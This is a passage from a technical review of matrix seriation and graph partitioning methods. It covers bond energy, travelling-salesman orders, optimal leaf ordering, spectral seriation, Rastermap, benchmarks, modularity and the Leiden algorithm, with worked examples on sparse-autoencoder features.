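Bond energy multiplies neighbouring entries, so it favours large values even when the rows don't match. Climer and Zhang give a small table with three identical rows. One order with the highest possible bond energy, 16, separates all three, while an order that looks more useful scores 15. In a similarity matrix, a hub would have a strong bond with many rows just because its row has large values.

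Finding the order with the highest bond energy is a form of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Each row is a city, and rows with a stronger bond are closer together. Adding a dummy city at the same distance from all the others and cutting the tour there turns the tour into a line. The same method works for path length. Good software for the travelling salesman problem can handle thousands of cities.

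To avoid splitting groups, Climer and Zhang add more dummy cities, which cut the tour into several pieces. The links between pieces then add nothing to the tour's length, so minimizing that length no longer favors short links between them. In the seven-feature example, two dummy cities are enough to keep the legal features together, but Latin and medicine remain in the same piece. With four, the legal features form their own piece.

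The method also marks the boundaries between pieces, but the user has to choose the number of pieces. The average distance between neighbours within pieces never rises as that number increases, so it can't be used to make the choice. When Climer and Zhang divided 2,467 yeast genes into 100 pieces, 56 of the pieces contained a single gene. They suggest that many of these genes were outliers in noisy data.

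Simulated annealing can search for a good order under any score. It starts with some order and repeatedly tries a small random change, such as swapping two units. It keeps every improvement, and it keeps a change that worsens the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is called the temperature. At a high temperature the search accepts many bad changes, which helps it escape from an order that no single small change would improve. The temperature then falls gradually until the search accepts almost only improvements. Slower cooling usually gives better orders but takes longer.

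Integer programming can prove that an order is the best possible. Blanco, Marín and Puerto (2025), in *Exact Matrix Seriation through Mathematical Optimization*, wrote integer programs for bond energy and for stress, which adds up the differences between each cell of the matrix and the cells around it. Their general version has a yes-or-no variable for each row and each position it could take. It solved none of the 20-row matrices within an hour each.

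A second version has a variable for each pair of rows, recording whether one comes directly after the other, which turns the task into finding a best path. The program solved every matrix up to 100 by 100 for bond energy and for stress between a cell and its four direct neighbours. When stress also included the four diagonal neighbours, the program solved fewer than 10% of the larger matrices, because the best row order then depends on the column order.

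Exact methods may be only slightly better than heuristics. On five real tables, the ordinary bond energy algorithm reached the best possible bond energy four times and missed it by 10% once. The proof also shows only that an order has the best possible score. For the seven features above, an exact program that minimised path length would still split the legal group.

### Orders from a tree

Hierarchical clustering builds its tree by merging the two closest clusters at each step, so the result depends on how one measures the distance between clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their two closest members, complete linkage uses the distance between their two farthest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each cluster. Ward's method merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total spread within clusters.

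Every cluster in the tree stays together when the leaves are listed from left to right. In the seven-feature example, the legal features merge first, so no leaf order can separate them. The drawback is that a bad early merge also keeps its features together in every leaf order the tree allows.

The order of the two branches at each of a tree's $n-1$ forks is arbitrary, so the tree has $2^{n-1}$ possible leaf orders, or about $6\times10^{29}$ for 100 units. Suppose a tree of four temperature features joins T1 with T2, T3 with T4, and then the two pairs. The order T1, T2, T3, T4 shows a smooth band, but the same tree also allows T2, T1, T4, T3, which puts the neighbouring temperatures T2 and T3 at opposite ends.

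Optimal leaf ordering finds the leaf order with the shortest path. For each branch of the tree, it records the shortest path through that branch for every possible pair of end leaves. Let $M_v(i,j)$ be the shortest path through branch $v$ that starts at leaf $i$ and ends at leaf $j$. If $v$ consists of a left branch $a$ and a right branch $b$, then

$$M_v(i,j)=\min_{h,\,l}\,\left[M_a(i,h)+d_{hl}+M_b(l,j)\right]$$

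where $h$ is the last leaf of $a$ and $l$ is the first leaf of $b$. The calculation works upwards from single leaves to the whole tree, and its running time grows with $n^3$. In effect, the tree decides which units stay together and path length decides how they line up. This removes most of the arbitrariness, but ties can remain, and a different linkage may produce a different tree.

VAT (Visual Assessment of Tendency) begins with one unit and repeatedly adds the unit closest to any already in the list. The links it follows form a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the units with the smallest total dissimilarity. Starting from Latin, VAT would add L1, then the other legal features, then money and medicine, so the legal features stay together.

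VAT only needs each new unit to be close to one earlier unit, which may be far back in the list, so neighbors in the ordering can be dissimilar. Money and medicine, for example, end up side by side despite a dissimilarity of 9. VAT is closely related to single linkage, and in both methods a chain of intermediate units can merge two groups.

### Which methods find good orders

Hahsler tested more than 20 methods on ten real data sets and two kinds of artificial data. The real data sets had 24 to 229 items each and included graves, votes in the US Congress, animals and genes. One kind of artificial data consisted of distances between random points on a line, and many methods found the perfect order. The other consisted of distances between random points on a plane, which have no natural linear order, and the results depended on the score.

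Methods that compare all pairs did best on anti-Robinson events in the random and real data. These included simulated annealing for linear seriation and for 2-SUM, spectral seriation (which uses an eigenvector of the matrix), and multidimensional scaling (which places the units along a line so that their distances match the dissimilarities as closely as possible). Travelling-salesman methods and plain hierarchical clustering did poorly. The ranking for path length was roughly the reverse, with the travelling-salesman method first and optimal leaf ordering second.

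On data sets of around 100 items, a version of simulated annealing for 2-SUM took about 20 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop and produced the orderings with the fewest anti-Robinson events. Spectral seriation and multidimensional scaling took about 5 milliseconds, and their counts were on average less than 20% above the best found. Tree-based methods were also fast, but their counts were more than 40% above the best.

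For larger matrices, running time affects the choice of method. Within a five-minute limit, two annealing methods for linear seriation could order only around 1,000 and 2,000 items, while spectral seriation, multidimensional scaling, the travelling-salesman method and optimal leaf ordering could each order about 10,000. Since the running times of these four methods grow roughly with the cube of the number of items, ordering a dictionary of 131,072 features could take about a week on the same laptop, if the matrix fitted in memory.

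Hahsler measured how well each method did on the scores, but not how clearly a reader can see the groups. Behrisch, Bach and colleagues (2016) argue in *Matrix Reordering Methods for Table and Network Visualization* that researchers don't agree on a score and should therefore judge methods by the visual patterns they reveal.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReorderBench*, made this kind of test possible on a large scale. They generated about 8.5 million symmetric matrices, a third of them with only zeros and ones, in sizes from 100 by 100 to 400 by 400. Each matrix contains 1 to 15 copies of one of four patterns:

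- blocks on the diagonal
- blocks off the diagonal, which show links between two separate sets of units
- stars, the bright crosses that hubs make
- bands, which here are thin lines parallel to the diagonal

The researchers then added noise and shuffled the rows and columns to varying degrees. Some of the noise was random, and some consisted of small false clusters.

To score a picture, their method looks for the area that best matches each planted pattern and calculates

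$$S = S^e\,(1-S^d)\,(1-S^v)$$

Here $S^e$ is the share of cells in the area that are nonzero. $S^d$ measures how far the nonzero cells are broken into separate pieces. $S^v$ measures violations of Robinson form and is always 0 for a matrix of zeros and ones. If 90 of 100 cells in an area are filled and connected, the score is 0.9. If they form two equal pieces, it falls to about 0.76. The score for the whole picture is an average over the patterns that gives larger patterns more weight. In a test with three experts, this score matched their judgements better than four existing scores, including anti-Robinson events.

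Zhu and colleagues compared 45 existing methods. The table shows some of their results, each as a fraction of the same matrix's score before shuffling. "Graded" matrices have values between 0 and 1.

| Method | Blocks, zeros and ones | Blocks, graded | Stars, zeros and ones | Bands, zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.895 | 0.727 | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| Optimal leaf ordering (Ward) | 0.892 | 0.836 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
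| Bond energy (travelling salesman) | 0.852 | 0.780 | 0.433 | 0.273 |
| Multidimensional scaling | 0.763 | 0.539 | 0.441 | 0.238 |
| Spectral seriation (normalised) | 0.726 | 0.517 | 0.344 | 0.228 |
| Zhu and colleagues' neural network | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.828 | 0.757 |

SPIN (Sorting Points Into Neighborhoods) repeatedly moves each row to where it fits best in the order, making large moves first and small ones later.

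For blocks, optimal leaf ordering was among the best methods, while spectral seriation and multidimensional scaling were well behind. This ranking is almost the reverse of Hahsler's for anti-Robinson events. Apparently, an order can follow the overall trend of a matrix well and still scatter the members of its blocks.

The bond energy method also did well, although it scores only adjacent features. This is probably because everything outside the planted blocks is zero apart from noise, so moving from one group to any other lowers the score by about the same amount. Similarities between features in a real network are probably less uniform, and optimal leaf ordering looks safer there because its tree keeps the features in each group together.

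The benchmark's bands are at most four cells wide, while the similarities between the temperature features fade gradually over many steps, so the low scores for bands don't mean that these methods would fail on the temperature features. The neural network's results also need some caution, because its training matrices came from the same generator as the test matrices.

### Rastermap and recordings of brain neurons

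Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record tens of thousands of neurons at once. Stringer, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Rastermap*, describe a method that combines a global score with a neighbour-only one. It works in five steps:

1. It puts each neuron's activity on the same scale and reduces the recording to its main patterns, usually 100 to 400 of them.
2. It divides the neurons into about 100 clusters with similar activity.
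3. It measures how strongly each cluster's activity correlates with every other cluster's at the same moment or shortly afterwards, and keeps the highest value. The result shows which cluster tends to fire first.
4. It orders the clusters so that their similarity matrix matches a target matrix as closely as possible.
5. It creates ten positions for each cluster along this order and puts every neuron in the position that best fits its activity.

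The target matrix is

$$M=(1-w)\,M^{\text{global}}+w\,M^{\text{local}}$$

In $M^{\text{global}}$, values decrease gradually with the distance between two clusters in the order. In $M^{\text{local}}$, they are high only for direct neighbours, as in the travelling salesman problem. The user chooses $w$, between 0 and 1. To improve the match, the program tries moving single clusters to every other position, then runs of two, three or more clusters. Moving runs helps when a group is in one piece but in the wrong place. Ordering 100 clusters takes less than 10 seconds.

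Stringer and colleagues tested Rastermap on 6,000 simulated neurons in five groups, including two whose neurons fired in sequence. Rastermap kept the sequences in order better than the other methods tested, such as t-SNE and UMAP, two common techniques for mapping complex data. These often split groups and placed the pieces far apart. Rastermap probably had an advantage because the simulation contained the kinds of sequences it is designed to find. Most of the variation between repeated runs came from the clustering in step 2.

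The researchers applied Rastermap to a recording of 66,318 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex and found a group they had not known about. These neurons were active in a rewarded corridor only until the reward arrived. The researchers also applied the method to artificial networks that play Atari games. In the racing game Enduro, mostly separate groups of artificial neurons were active by day, at night, in fog and on ice.

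Rastermap was much less useful for a mouse's responses to 5,000 natural images, and for those of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Visual neurons differ in several ways, including the position, angle and fineness of the detail they respond to, and a single ordering cannot represent all of these. Stringer and colleagues illustrated the problem with simulated neurons spread over a square. The order wound back and forth to fill the square, so neurons close together in the square could end up far apart in the list.

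They recommend other methods for data like these, and separate quantitative tests for any pattern Rastermap reveals. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, for example, used Rastermap only to draw heat maps and ran its clustering on the unsorted data.

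## Ordering by eigenvectors

Spectral seriation gives each unit a number from an eigenvector of a matrix and sorts the units by these numbers, whereas annealing and travelling-salesman methods search for a good order by trying out changes. Under strict conditions, spectral seriation provably finds the correct order. It is less reliable for finding blocks, because with three or more groups the sorted list can mix the members of two of them.

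### From positions to real numbers

The method starts from the 2-SUM score. In terms of similarities, this is

$$\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,(p_i-p_j)^2$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of units $i$ and $j$, and $p_i$ is the position of unit $i$, a whole number from 1 to $n$. (The earlier formula for 2-SUM used $1/(1+d_{ij})$ as the similarity.) For the three legal and three recipe features, the grouped order scores 18.9 and the alternating order 44.1.

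Finding the order with the lowest score is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large matrix. Atkins, Boman and Hendrickson (1998), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Seriation and the Consecutive Ones Problem*, describe a way around this. They replace each position $p_i$ with a real number $x_i$, which can take any value, and add two conditions:

$$\sum_i x_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i x_i^2 = 1$$

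Adding the same amount to every $x_i$ leaves the score unchanged, so the first condition fixes the average at zero. Without the second condition, setting every $x_i$ to zero would give a perfect score of zero.

The solution is an eigenvector of the Laplacian matrix, $L$. The diagonal entry of $L$ for a unit is the sum of that unit's similarities to all the others, and the other entries are $-s_{ij}$. The score is $\mathbf{x}^T L\,\mathbf{x}$. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers $\mathbf{v}$ that multiplying by $L$ only rescales, so that $L\mathbf{v}=\lambda\mathbf{v}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A list with the same number for every unit is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Any $\mathbf{x}$ that meets the two conditions is a mixture of the other eigenvectors, and its score is a weighted average of their eigenvalues. The lowest possible score is therefore the smallest of these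 eigenvalues, called the Fiedler value after the mathematician Miroslav Fiedler. Its eigenvector, the Fiedler vector, is the solution.

For the legal and recipe features, every diagonal entry of the Laplacian is 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.9. The other entries are −0.8 within a topic and −0.1 between topics. The eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvalue | How often | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | once | the same number for all six features |
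| 0.6 | once | one number for the legal features and its negative for the recipe features |
| 2.7 | four times | differences within a topic, such as 1 for L1, −1 for L2 and 0 for the rest |

We can check the second row by multiplying the Laplacian's row for L1 by the list (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), which gives 1.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6.

The Fiedler vector is therefore 0.41 for each legal feature and −0.41 for each recipe feature. Sorting the features by these values separates the two groups and correctly leaves the features within each group unordered.

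For the six temperature features, the Fiedler vector is −0.65, −0.27, −0.08, 0.08, 0.27, 0.65, so sorting the features by their entries recovers the order from freezing to boiling. The steps between entries are 0.37 at the ends and 0.16 in the middle, although every neighbouring pair is equally similar. A large gap in a Fiedler vector therefore does not by itself show that a group ends there.

### When sorting gives the right order

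Atkins and colleagues proved that the method works for any matrix that can be reordered into Robinson form, provided that the Fiedler value has only one eigenvector, apart from rescaling, and that no two entries of that eigenvector are equal. Sorting the entries in ascending or descending order then puts the matrix into Robinson form, and no other order does.

Shuffling the units shuffles the entries of the Fiedler vector in the same way, so it is enough to show that the entries are monotonic when the units are already in Robinson order.

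The proof looks at the steps between neighbouring entries, $y_i = x_{i+1}-x_i$. Subtracting each row of the equation $L\mathbf{x}=\lambda\mathbf{x}$ from the next gives an equation for the steps alone, $M\mathbf{y}=\lambda\mathbf{y}$. The matrix $M$ has the same eigenvalues as $L$, except for the 0 that belongs to the constant list. For three units,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix} 2s_{12}+s_{13} & s_{13}-s_{23}\\ s_{13}-s_{12} & 2s_{23}+s_{13}\end{pmatrix}$$

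In Robinson form, $s_{13}$ can't exceed $s_{12}$ or $s_{23}$, so neither off-diagonal entry is positive. With more units, the off-diagonal entries of $M$ are sums of differences like these, so they can't be positive either.

Subtracting $M$ from a large enough multiple of the identity matrix gives a matrix with no negative entries. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, such a matrix has an eigenvector with no negative entries for its largest eigenvalue. The subtraction reverses the order of the eigenvalues, so this eigenvector belongs to the smallest eigenvalue of $M$, which is the Fiedler value. All the steps are therefore zero or positive, so the entries of the Fiedler vector never decrease.

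The first three temperature features have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so $M$ has 2.2 on its diagonal and −0.2 elsewhere. $M$ has an eigenvalue of 2.0 for two equal steps up and 2.4 for a step up followed by an equal step down, so the list that keeps going in one direction has the smaller eigenvalue.

The relaxed problem allowed any real numbers, so the sorted order might not have the lowest 2-SUM score. Fogel, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Convex Relaxations for Permutation Problems*, proved that it does for one class of Robinson matrices. They report that Laurent and Seminaroti later extended the result to all Robinson matrices.

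For other matrices, sorting units by the Fiedler vector is only a heuristic that tends to put strongly linked units near each other (*Loop-Extrusion Linkage*, 2026). The heuristic gets worse as noise increases (*Wireless Node Ranking via Fourier-Driven Maximum-Likelihood Estimation (extended version)*, 2026).

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, used the heuristic on a small network with 500 hidden neurons, trained to add numbers modulo 97. In their matrix, two neurons were strongly coupled if they were active on the same inputs and had similar output weights. After sorting, the heat map showed a band along the diagonal. The 2.5% of pairs closest together in the sorted order had an average coupling 2.1 times that of the 2.5% farthest apart, while a random order showed no difference. But a random order is a weak comparison, because sorting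 by the Fiedler vector brings strongly coupled units together even in many matrices with no real structure. A fairer test would apply the same sorting to randomised couplings.

### Ties, separate pieces and PQ-trees

The legal and recipe features don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the Fiedler vector has ties. Atkins and colleagues handle such cases with a longer procedure:

1. Subtract the smallest similarity between any two units from all the similarities. This leaves the Fiedler vectors unchanged.
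2. If the units now fall into pieces with no similarity between them, order each piece separately. The pieces can then go in any order.
3. If they form a single piece, sort them by the Fiedler vector.
4. If some units tie, repeat the procedure on those units alone.

If a Robinson order exists, a single piece always has just one Fiedler vector after step 1. Step 4 is then safe because each unit outside a tie is equally similar to all the units in it, so the order within the tie affects nothing else.

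The result is a PQ-tree, which represents every correct order. Its leaves are the units, and each internal node is either a P-node, whose branches can go in any order, or a Q-node, whose branches can only be reversed as a whole. A P-node with $k$ branches therefore multiplies the number of orders by $k!$, and a Q-node by 2.

For the legal and recipe features, step 1 subtracts 0.1, which leaves no similarity between the two topics, so they become the branches of a P-node. Within each topic, all similarities are equal, so subtracting the smallest leaves three unconnected features, which form another P-node. The tree allows 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 orders, the same number as before. If three neighbouring temperature features replaced the recipe features, they would form a Q-node, and the number would fall to 2 × 6 × 2 = 24. A PQ-tree can therefore show which parts of an order carry information, which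 a heat map can't.

The procedure returns a tree even if no Robinson order exists. One can check by reordering the matrix with any order from the tree. If the result isn't in Robinson form, no Robinson order exists.

In practice, the procedure needs a tolerance for ties. *PQser* (Concas, Fenu and Rodriguez, 2017) describes software that by default treats two entries as equal only if they differ by less than $10^{-8}$. If the legal and recipe matrix were measured, small errors would give the three legal features slightly different entries. The tree would then probably be a single Q-node with two orders, which would make an accidental order look certain.

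Computing the eigenvector takes most of the time. The usual algorithm, Lanczos, repeatedly multiplies the matrix by a vector, so it is fast if most similarities are zero. Atkins and colleagues say that it often needs only about $\sqrt{n}$ multiplications. Fogel and colleagues computed the Fiedler vector of such a sparse matrix, for a DNA sequence of a million base pairs, in less than a minute on a desktop computer. The estimate of a week for ordering 131,072 features assumed a full matrix. Keeping only each feature's strongest similarities would probably cut this time greatly, though it might split the features into disconnected sets.

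### Three groups on one line

Suppose the SAE also has three features that respond to chess (C1, C2, C3). As before, the similarity is 0.8 within a topic and 0.1 between topics. The Laplacian now has an eigenvalue of 0 once, 0.9 twice and 3.0 six times. Because the Fiedler value of 0.9 occurs twice, its eigenvectors form a plane. A list of numbers, one per feature, lies in this plane if all features in a topic have the same number and the three topics' numbers add up to zero.

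Giving legal features 1, recipe features 0 and chess features −1 separates all three groups. The values 1, 1 and −2 are equally valid, but they tie the legal and recipe features, so sorting may mix them. Which vector the software returns depends on details such as its starting point. Only three directions in the plane cause an exact tie, but near any of them the values for two groups are so close that small measurement errors can mix the groups.

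The same problem can occur when there is only one Fiedler vector. If chess has a similarity of 0.05 to the other topics instead of 0.1, the Fiedler value is 0.45 and occurs once. Its eigenvector is proportional to 1 for legal, 1 for recipe and −2 for chess, so it separates the most distant group, chess, from the other two, but the legal and recipe features always tie. They are separated only by the next eigenvector, which has an eigenvalue of 0.75 and is proportional to 1, −1 and 0.

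With exact data, the longer procedure would separate the legal and recipe features. With real data, the ties would be only approximate, so step 4 would never run. This may be one reason spectral seriation did worse than optimal leaf ordering on blocks in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, where a matrix could contain many blocks.

Using several eigenvectors as coordinates solves this problem. With the two eigenvectors for 0.45 and 0.75, the legal features are at (1, 1), the recipe features at (1, −1) and the chess features at (−2, 0), before rescaling, so no two groups coincide. When all three groups are equally far apart, any two perpendicular vectors of equal length from the plane work just as well, because choosing a different pair only rotates or reflects the picture.

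*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains why this works for any number of groups. If $k$ groups have no similarity between them, and each is connected within itself, the eigenvalue 0 occurs exactly $k$ times. Its eigenvectors are constant on each group, and together they give members of the same group identical coordinates and members of different groups different coordinates. If the groups are weakly linked, the coordinates change a little, and a clustering method such as k-means can usually still find the groups.

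*Diffusion-Guided Renormalization of Neural Systems via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes a neural network modelled on the brain, with several communities of neurons. The Fiedler vector separated excitatory neurons from inhibitory ones. The communities appeared only in the next four eigenvectors, so sorting by the Fiedler vector alone would have missed them.

### Normalised Laplacians

A single poorly connected unit can also determine the Fiedler vector. Suppose we add a stray feature to the six legal and recipe features, with a similarity of 0.05 to each. The eigenvector that separates the stray feature from the rest has an eigenvalue of 0.35, while the one that separates legal from recipe has 0.65. The first is the Fiedler vector because its eigenvalue is smaller, and it gives all six topic features the same number, so it does not separate the two groups.

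Normalised Laplacians reduce this problem by taking into account each unit's total similarity to the others, $d_i$. One version, $L_{\text{rw}}$, divides every row of the Laplacian by $d_i$. The score is the same as before, but the conditions become

$$\sum_i d_i x_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i d_i x_i^2 = 1$$

A unit with a small $d_i$ now needs a very large $x_i$ to balance the others, which raises the eigenvalue of an eigenvector that separates it. In the example, the stray feature has a total similarity of 0.3, compared with 1.95 for each of the others. The eigenvector that separates it now has an eigenvalue of 1.03, while the one that separates legal from recipe features has an eigenvalue of 0.33. Sorting by the second eigenvector puts the legal features first, then the stray feature, then the recipe features.

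The other version, $L_{\text{sym}}$, divides each entry by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. It has the same eigenvalues as $L_{\text{rw}}$, but the $i$-th entry of each eigenvector is multiplied by $\sqrt{d_i}$. Sorting these entries directly would push well-connected units towards the ends of the list, so one should divide them by $\sqrt{d_i}$ first.

Normalising has two drawbacks. Atkins and colleagues proved their theorem for the ordinary Laplacian, so it doesn't guarantee the right order for the normalised one. The result also depends on the diagonal of the similarity matrix, which has no effect on the ordinary Laplacian. In the example, counting each feature's similarity of 1 to itself changes the two eigenvalues to 0.25 and 0.22, so the eigenvector that separates the groups still comes first, but by a small margin.

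### Circles and curves

Some units have a natural order with no beginning or end. Suppose seven features respond to the days of the week, and their similarity depends only on how many days apart they are, counting the shorter way round. No linear order puts this matrix into Robinson form, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. The Fiedler value occurs twice, and one of its eigenvectors is proportional to these numbers:

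| Days | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

Sorting this vector folds the week in half and puts Tuesday next to Sunday. Other vectors from the same plane fold it in other places. In *The seriation problem in the presence of a double Fiedler value*, Concas, Fenu and colleagues (2022) studied five units in a circle, each similar only to its two neighbours. Sorting can produce 15 of the 60 possible orders (counting an order and its reverse as one), depending on the vector and how ties are broken.

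Two eigenvectors together give each unit a point in the plane, and sorting the points by angle gives the circular order. Recanati, Kerdreux and d'Aspremont (2018), in *Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering*, proved that this works if similarity depends only on the number of steps around the circle and never increases with it. The points are then evenly spaced on a circle in the right order. A heat map has to break the circle at some point, so the similarity between the first and last units appears as bright patches in the two corners away from the diagonal.

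Units on an ordinary line form a curve when one eigenvector is plotted against another. For the temperature features, the eigenvector after the Fiedler vector has an eigenvalue of 3.0 and is proportional to 2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 2. Freezing and boiling have the same value even though their similarity is 0, so this eigenvector alone would make the two extremes look like a group. When it is plotted against the Fiedler vector, the features form an arch with freezing at one end and boiling at the other. Such a plot can help distinguish a gradient from groups, which would form separate clumps.

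Recanati and colleagues also used these curves to make ordering more reliable. Their method has three steps:

1. It uses several eigenvectors to give each unit a point.
2. It fits a straight line through each point and its nearest neighbours, and uses distances along these lines to build a new similarity matrix.
3. It applies ordinary spectral seriation to the new matrix, or sorts by angle if the order is circular.

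This takes only about twice as long as the basic method. In tests on 500 units in a band, the order stayed almost perfect at a noise level where the basic method's score had fallen by half.

The researchers also used the method to order DNA fragments from the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome is circular. The basic method failed because repeated sequences made some distant fragments look similar. The new matrix split into several pieces, but the researchers could join them using the original similarities. The final order agreed with the known genome at 99.5% on Kendall's tau, which is 100% for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The method assumes that the units lie along a curve, which may not be true of neurons or features in separate groups.

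### Convex relaxations

Spectral seriation drops the requirement that positions be the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. Fogel and colleagues kept these positions but allowed a unit to be split across several of them. A table records the fraction of each unit in each position, with no negative entries and every row and column adding up to 1. Minimising the 2-SUM score over such tables is a convex problem, so if no small change can improve a solution, no other solution is better.

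Without a further condition, the solution does not order the features. If each of six features is split equally across all six positions, every feature has an average position of 3.5 and the score is zero. Fogel and colleagues therefore required one chosen unit to come at least one position before another, which also rules out reversed copies of an order. They added a term that favours tables close to a true order. To turn the final table into an order, they randomly generated many candidate orders from it and kept the one with the lowest score.

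They tested the method on 59 Iron Age graves, comparing the results with an order that the statistician David Kendall had made by hand, and on 30 artificial variables with a known order. The table shows median Kendall's tau for the graves and Kendall's tau for the variables:

| Data | Fiedler vector | Relaxation | Relaxation with about half of the pairwise orders given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
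| Variables, no noise | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Variables, moderate noise | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Variables, heavy noise | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

On its own, the relaxation was clearly worse than the Fiedler vector on the variables unless the noise was heavy, in which case the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Its main advantage is that users can add what they already know, for example that one grave is older than another or that two DNA fragments are a certain distance apart. But the best results needed about half of the pairwise orders, which for 30 variables is more than 230 pairs.

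The relaxation also takes much more computation, because it has $n^2$ variables. Standard software handles a few hundred units efficiently, but a dictionary of 131,072 features would need about 17 billion variables. Fogel and colleagues suggest using the Fiedler vector first and the relaxation only to refine parts of the order. This could help with DNA, where some distances are known in advance. Researchers looking for groups of neurons or features seldom have comparable information about the order.

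## Dividing the matrix into blocks

Partitioning methods mark the boundaries between groups, which an ordering does not. Each method scores possible divisions of the units and searches for one that scores well, usually without ordering the units first. Most treat the similarity matrix as a graph in which the units are points and the links between them are weighted by similarity.

All of these methods produce groups that don't overlap within a single result. They differ in which groupings they score highly and in how much control the user has over the number of groups.

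### Cuts and spectral clustering

The simplest score is the cut, which is the total similarity between units in different groups. The division with the lowest cut often just separates one unit from the rest. Two other scores, RatioCut and Ncut, correct for the size of the groups. For two groups $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{RatioCut}=\frac{\text{cut}}{|A|}+\frac{\text{cut}}{|B|}\qquad \text{Ncut}=\frac{\text{cut}}{\text{vol}(A)}+\frac{\text{cut}}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

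where $|A|$ is the number of units in $A$ and $\text{vol}(A)$ adds up each of those units' total similarity to all other units. The table compares two ways of dividing the three legal features, the three recipe features and the stray feature that has a similarity of 0.05 to each of them. Lower scores are better.

| Division | Cut | RatioCut | Ncut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray feature from the rest | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
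| Legal features from the rest | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Only Ncut gives the better score to the division that separates the two topics. Ncut is also the sum of two probabilities in a random walk that moves from feature to feature with probability proportional to their similarity. The chance of leaving the legal group in one step is 1.05/5.85 = 0.18, and the chance of leaving the other group is 0.17, which add up to the Ncut of 0.35.

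Minimising either score exactly is NP-hard. Spectral clustering uses the same shortcut as spectral seriation, replacing group labels with real numbers. The ordinary Laplacian gives an approximate answer for RatioCut, and the normalised one for Ncut. To find $k$ groups, the method

1. computes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues,
2. uses each unit's entries in these eigenvectors as its coordinates, and
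3. divides the resulting points into $k$ groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

Spectral clustering requires the user to choose $k$ in advance, and its result can be far from the best division. Von Luxburg gives the example of a graph shaped like a ladder with half of its rungs missing. The best way to halve a 400-point version is to cut across the ladder, which breaks 2 links, but spectral clustering always cuts it lengthwise, which breaks 100.

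### Modularity

Modularity compares the similarity inside each group with the amount one would expect from how well connected its units are. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, use a version with a resolution parameter, $\gamma$:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_c\left(2w_c-\gamma\,\frac{K_c^2}{2m}\right)$$

Here $w_c$ is the total similarity inside group $c$, counting each pair once. $K_c$ adds up the total similarity of each unit in group $c$ to all units, and $2m$ is the same sum over all units. Higher values of $Q$ are better.

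In effect, putting two units in the same group adds their similarity to the score and subtracts $\gamma$ times their expected similarity. Without the stray feature, each legal or recipe feature has a total similarity of 1.9, so $2m$ is 11.4 and the expected similarity of any two features is 1.9 × 1.9/11.4 = 0.32. With $\gamma=1$, grouping two features raises the score if they are from the same topic (0.8 is more than 0.32) and lowers it if they are from different topics (0.1 is less), so the best partition has two groups, one for each topic.

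The user doesn't set the number of groups, but a higher $\gamma$ gives more and smaller groups. Here the two topics remain the best grouping for any $\gamma$ between 0.32 and 2.53.

Modularity can merge small groups in a large graph, a weakness known as the resolution limit. Suppose the matrix contains four copies of the legal and recipe features, with no similarity between copies. The total $2m$ rises to 45.6, and the expected similarity between a legal and a recipe feature falls to 0.08. This is below their actual similarity, which is still 0.1, so modularity merges the two groups within each copy. With three copies it would still separate them. In a dictionary of thousands of features, a few broad groups may therefore contain many smaller ones.

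### The Constant Potts objective

The Constant Potts Model avoids the resolution limit by comparing every similarity with the same number:

$$H=\sum_c\left(w_c-\gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of units in group $c$. Each pair in a group adds its similarity minus $\gamma$, so the average similarity should be above $\gamma$ within groups and below it between them. Again, the user chooses $\gamma$ rather than the number of groups. This table shows the best partitions for the two topics and for the six temperature features:

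| $\gamma$ | Legal and recipe features | Temperature features |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | one group | one group |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | the two topics | one group |
| 0.4 to 0.67 | the two topics | two groups of three |
| 0.67 to 0.8 | the two topics | three pairs |
| Above 0.8 | six single features | six single features |

At $\gamma=0.5$, both matrices give two groups of three, although the temperature features form a band with no boundaries. When several values of $\gamma$ are tried, the two topics stay the same over most of the range, while the temperature features split in new places as $\gamma$ rises.

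Shilov and colleagues used this objective to find their neuron groups, with values of $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024. They pooled the results, so groups found at different values could overlap.

### The Leiden algorithm

Modularity and the Constant Potts Model only define what a good partition is. To search for one, researchers often use the Leiden algorithm, which starts with every unit in its own group and repeats three steps:

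1. It moves single units to other groups whenever this improves the score.
2. Within each group, it starts again from single units and merges them into well-connected parts, which may or may not add up to the whole group.
3. It turns each part into a single point and continues with this smaller graph, in which the parts begin in their groups from step 1.

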